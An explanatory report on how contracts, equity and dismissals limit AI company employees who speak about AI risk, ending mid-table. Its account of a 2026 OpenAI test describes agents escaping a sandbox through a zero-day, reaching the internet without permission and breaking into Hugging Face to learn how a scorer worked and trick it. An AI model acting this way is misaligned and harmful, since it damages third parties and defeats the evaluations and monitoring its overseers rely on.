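# Who can speak publicly about existential risk from AI, and how employers and funders limit critics

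## What does it mean to be permitted to speak about AI risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The worry about artificial intelligence (AI) is that developers will build systems as capable as people, or far more so, and fail to control them. Ilya Sutskever, then on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, co-wrote in 2023 that such systems could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", according to WDBO's *Sam Altman ouster spotlights rift over extinction threat posed by AI*. Some people use "existential" more loosely. An OpenAI engineer who wrote in February 2026 of the "existential threat" from AI was alluding to widespread job loss, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Other critics work on harms that AI systems already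 cause: discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and misinformation.

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their employees hold much of the evidence about how dangerous these systems are. Whether those employees can speak depends on what they want to say and what they would lose by saying it.

### What insiders know

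Anyone can use a company's released products and read what it publishes. Staff also see the training runs, the long computations that produce a model, and can check which behaviour a run rewarded. They see test results, including those from tests with the public safeguards switched off. They work with models the company has not released and may never release, and they are usually the first to hear of accidents.

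In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment without direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) later explained that the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know whose model was behind it. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had touched OpenAI's data, found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were the attackers,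 and told the public on 21 July. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, which draws on Reuters, puts the first contact between the companies later, around 20 July, after Hugging Face had called in the FBI.

Some OpenAI staff had seen parts of this much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and other agents reaching the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the on-call staff let the test continue. At the end of September, the *New York Times* reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Marcus (2026) reproduces the opening of that article in *OpenAI was warned, months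 before the Hugging Face incident*. The employees said executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The two were not authorised to speak publicly. The account relies on unnamed workers, although the newspaper also saw the messages.

Hugging Face, the victim, knew of the break-in before OpenAI's management did, and a few OpenAI employees knew of the warning signs before either. Insiders at OpenAI had the records needed to work out what had happened, even if they did not already know. OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions. Five weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI had allowed to read some of the agents' transcripts, reached a different view. They told Forlini that the agents could already produce answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer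 worked so that they could trick it. Hugging Face's logs alone would not have been enough to correct OpenAI's first account.

### What people say, and what stops them

"Speaking about AI risk" covers statements that carry very different costs:

- **AI in general is dangerous.** Sutskever's warning belongs here. It appeared on OpenAI's own blog.
- **The industry is moving too fast.** In July 2026 over a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI later endorsed the idea.
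- **My own employer is acting badly.** Jan Leike, a safety researcher, wrote on leaving OpenAI in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a remark quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).
- **Confidential facts.** These include test logs, internal emails and the design of an unreleased model.

A single text can both warn about AI in general and criticize an employer. Leike's farewell also called building smarter-than-human machines inherently dangerous, a claim OpenAI had been willing to publish itself. Only his remark about shiny products blamed the company. Criticism of an employer also tends to need confidential evidence. An employee who says her company tests its models carelessly but cannot show the logs has only her word against the company's.

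Contracts are the most visible of the obstacles to speaking publicly about AI risk. A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing confidential information. Some companies have also used non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism even when it is based on public facts.

Even when their contracts allow them to speak, employees can be dismissed, demoted or left out of the next project. Penalizing an employee for raising a concern is retaliation, and a stated reason that hides the real one is a pretext. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company's stated reason is genuine. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, it said they had broken its rules on sensitive information; one of them, Mikita Balesni, called the dismissals pretextual. KJZZ reported both accounts, along with the researchers' warning of a chilling effect, in which colleagues who have not been punished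 stay silent for fear that they will be.

Financial pressure can also limit what people say, though it acts more slowly. Employees of AI companies usually earn their promised shares over several years, a process called vesting, and lose any unvested shares if they leave early. Academics and nonprofits have no shares to lose, but they may depend on a company, or on a donor with a stake in one, for grants, computing power or access to models.

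Standing, meaning whether listeners believe a speaker and invite her back, is the hardest to define. Jasmine Wang, another of the three dismissed researchers, wrote that people inside OpenAI were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. OpenAI has denied the researchers' allegations. A law can forbid dismissing a researcher, but it can do little if her former colleagues stop answering her messages.

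Suppose an OpenAI engineer in the spring of 2026 believes that AI could end in catastrophe and that her company is testing its newest models without proper monitoring. She could post Sutskever's sentence under her own name with little risk, because OpenAI published it first. If she posted her concern about monitoring, she would be accusing her managers and revealing something about internal tests, and she might breach her contract and lose her job and shares. The two real employees who had that concern raised it by email, and it became public months later without their names.

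Employees have not always felt safe making even the safer statements. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter that warned of extinction and asked for better protection for whistleblowers. Every current OpenAI employee among them signed anonymously, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. The contrast with the thousand signatures of 2026 is suggestive, but the two letters asked for different things. The earlier one asked employers to change how they treat their critics, which brings it close to a complaint about one's own company. The later one asked for the whole industry to slow down, and its signers were harder to single out because there were so many of them.

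### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard vocabulary for this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who see an organisation getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for improvement, which he called voice. An organisation learns more from voice because it comes with reasons, whereas a departure alone shows only that something is wrong. Hirschman thought that fewer people complain when leaving is easy, and that more people leave when the organisation stifles complaint. Loyalty makes people less likely to leave and, in his account, more likely to speak up, because they want the organisation to recover.

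Hirschman's scheme fits customers better than employees. A manager has power over an employee that a shop doesn't have over a customer, and may see a complaint as disloyalty, so the most loyal employees can also be the quietest. Exit also doesn't always weaken voice. Hirschman came to accept this after 1989, when mass emigration from East Germany led people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets for change.

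Public resignations from AI companies combine what Hirschman called exit and voice. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, he had been shaken by METR's findings about a rival company's agents. The two chief executives endorsed slower development after he left, though this does not prove that he caused them to do so. By contrast, a researcher who promises not to criticise the company when she leaves has exit without voice, and the public learns only that she has gone.

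A whistleblower is an insider who reports specific wrongdoing or danger to a board, a regulator or the press, usually with facts that outsiders lack. Journalists often use the word more loosely, for anyone who criticises an AI company. The law forbids retaliation for some whistleblowers' reports, which are known as protected disclosures. A public dissenter disagrees openly with an employer or the industry and need not reveal anything secret; the staff who signed the July letter were dissenters. An outside critic does not work for the company and so has no job there to lose, but has to argue from what the company chooses to publish.

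Three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, several well-connected people were still asking for details. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quotes Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, asking the company to share far more. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and had since left, wanted a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, posted a list of thirteen points to explore. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report when its review was complete, and it did so on 26 August. Toner's and Schulman's past roles at OpenAI gave them a hearing in the press but did not get them access to the logs.

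METR then contracted Greenblatt to help read the agents' transcripts, and he discussed the work with OpenAI staff. The work gave him access to confidential records, which also left him open to suspicion if anything leaked. Balesni says that OpenAI's investigators later named Greenblatt as the suspected source of a leak, which Greenblatt denies.

### Why companies keep secrets

Some of this secrecy has good grounds, most plainly commercial advantage. A company that has spent heavily on a better model design loses much of the benefit if a rival can copy it. Hindustan Times reports that when Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, it still withheld "model architectures", the internal designs of its models, because it judged the risk of leaks too high.

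Spying is a real threat too. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee charged with stealing thousands of pages of AI secrets on behalf of China, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. In October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. Some of OpenAI's internal critics have wanted more secrecy. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had warned for years that outsiders, including foreign governments, could access the company's technology relatively easily. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. Concern for safety can therefore lead employees to argue for either more openness or more secrecy.

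Some information is also dangerous in itself. OpenAI's agents escaped through a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about. OpenAI reported it to the maker for repair. Publishing the details before the flaw was fixed would have made them available to other attackers.

These grounds justify withholding designs, passwords and unrepaired flaws. They are much weaker grounds for silence about whether a company heeded a warning, and they do not obviously settle how much it should publish after an accident. Forlini notes that Hugging Face's post-mortem included specific lines of code, while OpenAI's longer report included none and omitted the prompt, the written instructions its researchers gave the agents. OpenAI did not respond to her question about the prompt, so its reason for omitting it is unknown.

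The hardest cases involve facts that are both trade secrets and safety evidence. Current models write out their reasoning as they work, which researchers call a chain of thought, and OpenAI's staff relied on that text to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused but voiced his own concern about an industry race towards models that nobody can monitor. The company opened a leak investigation and questioned the three researchers it later dismissed. Balesni had been arguing inside OpenAI for companies to agree not to build models of that sort, and says he shared his proposal with Greenblatt only after removing company secrets and getting permission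 to speak to him. However carefully an employee of a frontier AI company edits a warning against a particular design, listeners will wonder whether her employer is building it.

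## What do contracts and company shares stop employees from saying?

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and warned them that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed the practice on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Five days later, she reproduced the documents in a follow-up for the news site Vox.

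### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff in salary and equity, which it issued as units in a holding company. Equity often made up most of an employee's expected pay. Staff assumed that the company could not take back vested units, just as it could not take back salary it had already paid. Because OpenAI was a private company, they could not sell their units on the stock market, as Google's employees can with their shares. They had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organises and in which investors buy shares from employees.

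Employees who left OpenAI received a letter and termination papers. In the copy that Vox published, the letter gave anyone with vested units 60 days to sign a release of claims or lose the units. Such a release is usually a promise not to sue, but this one also contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the clause, in which the employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a manner calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. A true statement can be derogatory, so a former employee could break the agreement by saying something accurate. Anyone who broke it would owe the company for any damages it suffered, with no upper limit.

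Employers sometimes pay departing employees to promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI offered no new money and only let employees who signed keep equity they already owned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

The letter allowed 60 days, but in two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven. One departing employee asked for another week to study the documents, and another asked for two. OpenAI's representatives resisted, and one wrote that refusing to sign "could impact your equity". Most people signed. One who refused and hired a lawyer then received different papers, without the threat to cancel his units. Under the new terms, he would keep the units but be ineligible for future tender offers. With no other market for the units, he could do very little with them.

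The holding company's incorporation documents gave OpenAI the authority for both threats. Under these documents, departing employees lost their vested units unless they signed a release within 60 days. OpenAI could also reduce the vested units of anyone it dismissed to zero, and it had absolute discretion over who took part in tender offers.

Employees promised to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever", and Piper reported that even admitting it existed was a breach. People who had signed could not explain their silence, and current staff had no easy way to find out what they would be asked to sign if they left. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 people might have signed, including some who by then worked on AI policy for governments or tested models for outside organisations. The figure is a rough upper limit, because it came from a list of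 former staff, several of whom replied that they had never signed. The post asked everyone who was free of the agreement to say so publicly, which would make the silence of others stronger evidence that they were still bound by it.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human can. He did not sign the exit agreement, even though he expected to lose his vested equity, which was worth nearly 2 million dollars, about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

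Kokotajlo had not signed the agreement, so he had not promised to keep it secret. He was free to reveal how OpenAI treated departing employees and to criticise the company based on public facts and his own opinions. But he was still under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement and had no right to publish what he had seen of its models.

OpenAI changed course within a week of Piper's first story. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on X on 18 May and promised that nobody would lose vested equity for refusing to sign. On 22 May he, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap answered questions at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI told former employees, in a memo seen by CNBC, that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not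 they had signed. That promise covered Kokotajlo's units.

OpenAI also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from the old ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to disparage the employee. Because of this exception, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

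OpenAI wrote in some emails that it was releasing the recipient from the clause, and in others only that it did not intend to enforce the agreement. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR and a former OpenAI employee, pointed out in a comment on the LessWrong post that the agreement she had signed could be changed only in writing by both sides, so the legal status of a one-sided email was unclear. Another former employee, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received permission to criticise the company but still seemed bound to conceal that there had ever been a ban. This person asked the human resources department for permission to mention the ban, and the department agreed.

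### What Altman had known

Altman wrote of the provision on cancelling equity, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

The signatures that Vox found are hard to reconcile with both accounts. Altman signed the holding company's incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, in three places. Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day condition, and Lightcap had signed the non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI did not respond when asked whether the documents contradicted Altman's statement.

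A former colleague, Todor Markov, later made the accusation in court. He was one of twelve former OpenAI employees who filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in April 2025. In a declaration attached to the brief, he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied directly to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices and how involved he was in them (Fortune, 2025). Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for some caution but not for dismissing sworn testimony.

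Altman signed the documents, so he had the chance to read the clauses, but he may not have read them. Chief executives do sign long documents that their lawyers drafted. Kwon's position is harder to defend, because the condition appeared in one plain sentence in the letter with his name on it.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI ever cancelled a departing employee's vested units, but it had little need to while nearly everyone signed the exit agreement. Altman's claim that the company had never clawed anything back would also have been true even if OpenAI had barred a former employee from every future share sale.

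### What speaking costs in shares

The May promises did not settle who could sell. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been eligible to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work", but former staff had worries beyond price. CNBC (2024) reported in June that one of them had emailed the company in late May to ask whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell their units back at "fair market value".

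The worry had some basis. In at least two earlier OpenAI tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of units, while current employees could sell $10 million, according to documents described by CNBC (2024). Former employees also usually sold months after current ones. Earlier offerings had penalised people who joined competitors, according to Fortune (2024). In June 2024 OpenAI announced that current and former employees would take part on equal terms, and it backed away from the forced-repurchase clause.

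Suppose an engineer holds vested units worth $6 million and unvested units worth $4 million. She thinks OpenAI tests its models carelessly, and she can make her case from public sources without revealing confidential information.

If she speaks while she works there and OpenAI dismisses her, she loses the 4 million. Under the old documents, the company could also have taken away the 6 million.

If she resigns first, she loses the 4 million whether or not she criticises anyone. Under the old terms, she would also have risked the 6 million if she refused to sign. Signing would have let her keep it, but a critical blog post could then have exposed her to a claim for damages larger than everything she owned.

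Now suppose she signed and sold what she could in the next tender offer. The lower limit for former staff let her cash in 2 million and left 4 million in units she could not sell without OpenAI's permission. If she had stayed, kept quiet and sold as a current employee, she could have cashed in all 6 million before resigning. The old limits therefore gave employees a financial reason to stay silent until after a sale.

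If OpenAI listed its shares on a stock exchange, its power over her would weaken much further. Insiders usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell, but she could then sell to anyone without OpenAI's permission.

| When she speaks | Shares at risk until May 2024 | Shares at risk under the promises of May and June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| In the job, and OpenAI dismisses her | $10 million | $4 million (unvested) |
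| After resigning, before any share sale | $6 million | None by promise, but she still holds $6 million that she cannot sell |
| After resigning and one share sale | $4 million | None, if she sold all $6 million |
| After a flotation, once she has sold | None, though she could still owe damages | None |

The right-hand column depends on company policy, which the company can change. A cautious former employee would sell all their shares at the first opportunity, and OpenAI has made that easier. In a later sale, employees could each sell up to $30 million in shares, and about 75 of them reached the limit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. Those 75 alone received more than $2.2 billion before tax, and people with that much money have far less to fear from a former employer.

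Many employees would rather keep their shares in the hope that the price rises. When Anthropic ran a share sale in April 2026, staff reportedly offered fewer shares than buyers wanted, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*. Augment is a marketplace for private shares and has an interest in the subject, so its account may be biased. If the account is right, these employees chose to keep their wealth tied to their employer, which gives them a reason to avoid harming the company even if no contract forbids it.

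Unvested shares are now the stronger restraint on employees, and they require no special contract clause. Jacob Coxon, for instance, left Anthropic in September 2026 before his had vested. OpenAI has eased the terms for new staff. It cut the wait before any equity vests from the usual twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). xAI made a similar change. An OpenAI executive told staff that the aim was to encourage new employees to take risks, though it is not clear that she meant criticising the company. Still, a new employee who becomes alarmed in her third month can now leave with some shares instead of none.

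### Anthropic's severance terms and DeepMind's non-competes

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses. After a LessWrong user claimed that the company had made departing employees sign them, co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed part of the claim on the forum in July 2024. He said Anthropic had by default included the clauses in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He also said that using them conflicted with the company's mission, that it had never tied them to vested equity, and that it had been removing them since 1 June. According to McCandlish, people who had signed were free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns.

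An employee who refused Anthropic's terms would have lost severance, which is offered on top of earned pay, while one who refused OpenAI's stood to lose shares they had already earned as part of their pay. Both companies' agreements involved secrecy, though. McCandlish regretted that some of Anthropic's had left it unclear whether signatories could reveal them. His promise also covered only concerns about safety, which left open what would happen to a former employee who criticised, for example, Anthropic's military contracts.

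Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had non-compete clauses that barred them from joining a rival for a set period after leaving, in some cases a year. Google kept paying them during that period. The company said that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce such clauses against ordinary employees.

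A non-compete does not forbid criticism, but it makes it harder to resign in protest, because the researcher most likely to object to one frontier AI company may want to continue her work at another. After a year's wait, her knowledge will also be less current, because the field changes quickly.

Much less is public about the exit agreements of 2025 and 2026 than about earlier ones. In May 2024, OpenAI said its standard agreement no longer forbade disparagement, and outsiders have to rely largely on that statement and on how former employees behave. It is somewhat reassuring that the twelve former employees who filed the 2025 brief took a position against OpenAI in court under their own names, less than a year after the company stopped threatening to cancel leavers' shares.

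### The limits of removing the clause

It is unclear how much the old clause kept former employees from speaking. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI employee, thought the LessWrong post had read a related term on interference with the business too broadly. He believed OpenAI meant to stop departing employees from taking its business relationships, and that the term did not prohibit everything that might harm the company. Barnes wrote that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She had assumed the agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and later legal advice led her to think the whole agreement was probably unenforceable.

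Barnes still thought that she and many other researchers had felt unable to criticise AI companies honestly outside a small circle. She put confidentiality agreements first among the reasons, because they cover anything an employee learned inside. She also listed informal pressure from companies, which could, for example, lose interest in joint research or make life harder for a critic's colleagues, and many researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts. METR depends on companies for access, so Barnes had experienced these pressures directly. Hers is only one person's account, but it explains why the June 2024 campaigners asked for more than an end to non-disparagement clauses.

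### The "Right to Warn" letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that warned of extinction, appeared on 4 June 2024. It was signed by eleven current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Of the seven who gave their names, including Kokotajlo and Hilton, only Neel Nanda of DeepMind still worked at either company. The prominent scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

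The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems, have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and have only weak duties to tell governments what they know and none to tell the public. They said that until governments can supervise the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from doing so. The usual whistleblower protections help little, they added, because they cover illegal acts and many of the feared risks are not yet regulated.

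They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. **No ban on criticism.** A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and should not punish critics through their vested equity.
2. **An anonymous channel.** Employees should be able to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation without revealing who they are.
3. **Open criticism.** Employees should be free to raise risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
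4. **A last resort.** A company should not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

William Saunders, one of the signatories, explained the principles in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. The first covers public facts and personal opinions, and the third also covers internal discussions. For example, if managers said privately that they did not care whether the company's systems made fair decisions, an employee could report this without revealing how the technology works. Under the second principle, Saunders wanted reports to reach every board member, a regulator and an outside technical expert at the same time. A phone line to a single director would not be enough, because the director could identify the caller and bury an embarrassing complaint.

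The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company. Saunders extended it to all confidential information related to a concern, which by his own definition includes trade secrets. He imagined an employee who reports a problem, waits 30 days for the reply promised in company policy, hears nothing, and then tells a journalist as little as she needs to. The signatories accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. But under this principle, the employee would often be the one to decide whether the process was adequate and whether it failed. A company that fears spies and competitors could fairly object to that. The signatories reply that a company will seldom face this problem if it builds a process its staff trust.

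The letter described no particular incident, and Platformer titled its commentary *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The signatories' agreements forbade them to publish specific evidence. Kokotajlo made only a general charge, telling the *New York Times* that OpenAI was "recklessly racing to be the first there". Saunders (2024) took the letter to a US Senate hearing that September and testified that he had resigned because he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI on its own.

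OpenAI responded to the letter by saying it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and it pointed to its anonymous hotline for staff. Google declined to comment to the *New York Times*. Neither company accepted the four principles as a set.

OpenAI and Anthropic have come closest to meeting the first principle. OpenAI had announced most of what it requires twelve days before the letter appeared, and Anthropic was already revising its contracts. Neither meets it fully, because OpenAI makes an exception for mutual agreements and Anthropic's commitment covers only safety concerns. Both companies have since published policies on raising concerns, but the second principle requires a channel that also reaches regulators and an independent body, which an internal hotline does not. Compliance with the third is hard to check from outside, as the dispute over OpenAI's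 dismissals in autumn 2026 illustrates. No frontier AI company is known to have adopted the fourth, so an employee who publishes confidential evidence because every other route has failed still has no promise from her employer that she will keep her job.

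## Have researchers been dismissed for raising concerns?

Google and OpenAI have both dismissed researchers soon after they criticised the company, and each time the company gave a reason other than the criticism. No court is known to have decided which side was right. Such cases are hard to judge partly because the same act can be both dissent and misconduct. For example, an employee who sends a document to an outside expert may be seeking advice about a danger and also breaking a secrecy rule.

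### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. It dealt with large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict which words come next. Google was already using such a model in its search engine.

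"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that training large language models uses a great deal of energy, and that the people most exposed to climate change gain least from the products. It also objected to the training text, which developers gather from the internet in quantities too large for anyone to check. As a result, the text over-represents the people who post most and carries their prejudices into the model. The paper used "stochastic parrot" to describe a language model that strings likely words together without any grasp of meaning, and it warned that readers tend to assume someone meant those words. All of these are present-day harms, and the paper did not discuss extinction.

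In November 2020 a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru answered that she would remove her name if Google told her who had objected and discussed the process with her team, and that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal email list for women and their allies, saying that Google's diversity efforts were achieving nothing and that people on the list should stop writing documents about diversity.

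Google replied that it accepted Gebru's resignation with immediate effect. The manager who wrote to her added that parts of her message to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, focused on the paper when he wrote to staff. He said that the authors had submitted it for internal review one day before its deadline, when Google required two weeks, and that they had ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru said she had never resigned and that Google had fired her.

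The main emails, which are public, show that Gebru made a conditional offer to leave on a date still to be agreed, and that Google chose to end her job at once, citing what she had written to colleagues. Dean's point about the deadline is weaker, because Gebru's supporters at Google published figures from the company's review records, and by their count nearly half of all papers reached reviewers with a day's notice or less. The paper passed peer review at an academic conference and appeared in March 2021, with Mitchell's name altered to "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that the episode had made some staff doubt their place at the company. Google investigated and changed its procedures for sensitive departures, but did not publish its findings.

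Outsiders still cannot tell how much the paper influenced Google's decision. The company might have dismissed any manager who sent that email, or it might have tolerated the email if the paper had been about something else.

Mitchell stayed and publicly criticised the company's treatment of Gebru. According to press reports in January 2021, she also used a program to search her work messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google locked her account that month and dismissed her on 19 February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company.

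Mitchell's lockout, her dismissal and Google's statement are on record, but the list of files she copied is not. If she mostly copied her own correspondence about Gebru, Google punished her for gathering evidence. But many employers would have dismissed her if she took trade secrets and colleagues' personal data, whatever she thought of Gebru's case.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. In an internal memo, he called the company's protection against theft by foreign governments "egregiously insufficient". After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members.

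OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. *The Information* reported that the company had accused him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, of leaking. OpenAI later told the *New York Times* that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure.

Most of what is known comes from Aschenbrenner, who described the dismissal in a podcast interview in June 2024. The newsletter thezvi reported the details in *OpenAI #8* with the caveat "at least according to Leopold". Aschenbrenner said that human resources formally warned him for sending the memo to the board. By his account, the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything he considered sensitive. When he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said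 that someone at the company told him the memo was why he was being dismissed rather than warned again.

Both sides agree that he raised security concerns, and he admits sharing the document. There is no public record of the conversation in which OpenAI supposedly said the memo was decisive. If his account is accurate, he arguably broke an OpenAI rule, and OpenAI penalized him more heavily because he had gone to the board.

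### Two disputes from 2026

Ryan Beiermeister led product policy at OpenAI. She opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let ChatGPT produce erotic conversation, because she doubted that the company could keep it away from teenagers or reliably block material about child abuse. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the following month that the company had accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation absolutely false, and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The evidence behind the accusation is not public and may never be, because employers usually keep such complaints confidential.

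In June 2026 a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, who now heads a think tank on AI safety, sued over his dismissal, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He claims xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot, Grok, as Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports. The complaint gives only his account, but if the case goes ahead, both sides may have to hand over internal messages and testify under oath, which is often how outsiders learn an employer's real reasons.

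### OpenAI's dismissal of Balesni, Korbak and Wang

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang all voiced alarm under their own names while working on safety at OpenAI. The newsletter thezvi collected some of their posts. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10 per cent. Wang warned of the danger of "speeding towards RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

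Inside the company, they wanted developers to keep models' chains of thought readable and to let outsiders check the work. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on the value of reading those chains of thought, whose co-authors included Wang and leading figures from several AI companies. In the summer of 2026 Balesni posted Greenblatt's proposal against less readable designs to an internal channel that included Pachocki, the chief scientist. He later discussed his own version with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and had complained internally that METR would get too little access. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development to let safety research catch up, and signed the July letter that asked for it.

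While investigating the leak to *The Information* about Astra's design, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Hindustan Times, the investigators saw that some of the researchers had set the encrypted messaging app Signal to delete their chats with Greenblatt automatically. A week later, OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous meetings at 2 pm and dismissed them. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

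News of the firings broke on 1 October. Washenko (2026) described the alleged recipient of the information as an external AI safety group in *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*. In its first statement, OpenAI accused three unnamed people of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". The researchers say they received no written explanation and that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason in conversation. The table draws on Hindustan Times, KJZZ and The Indian Express.

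| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
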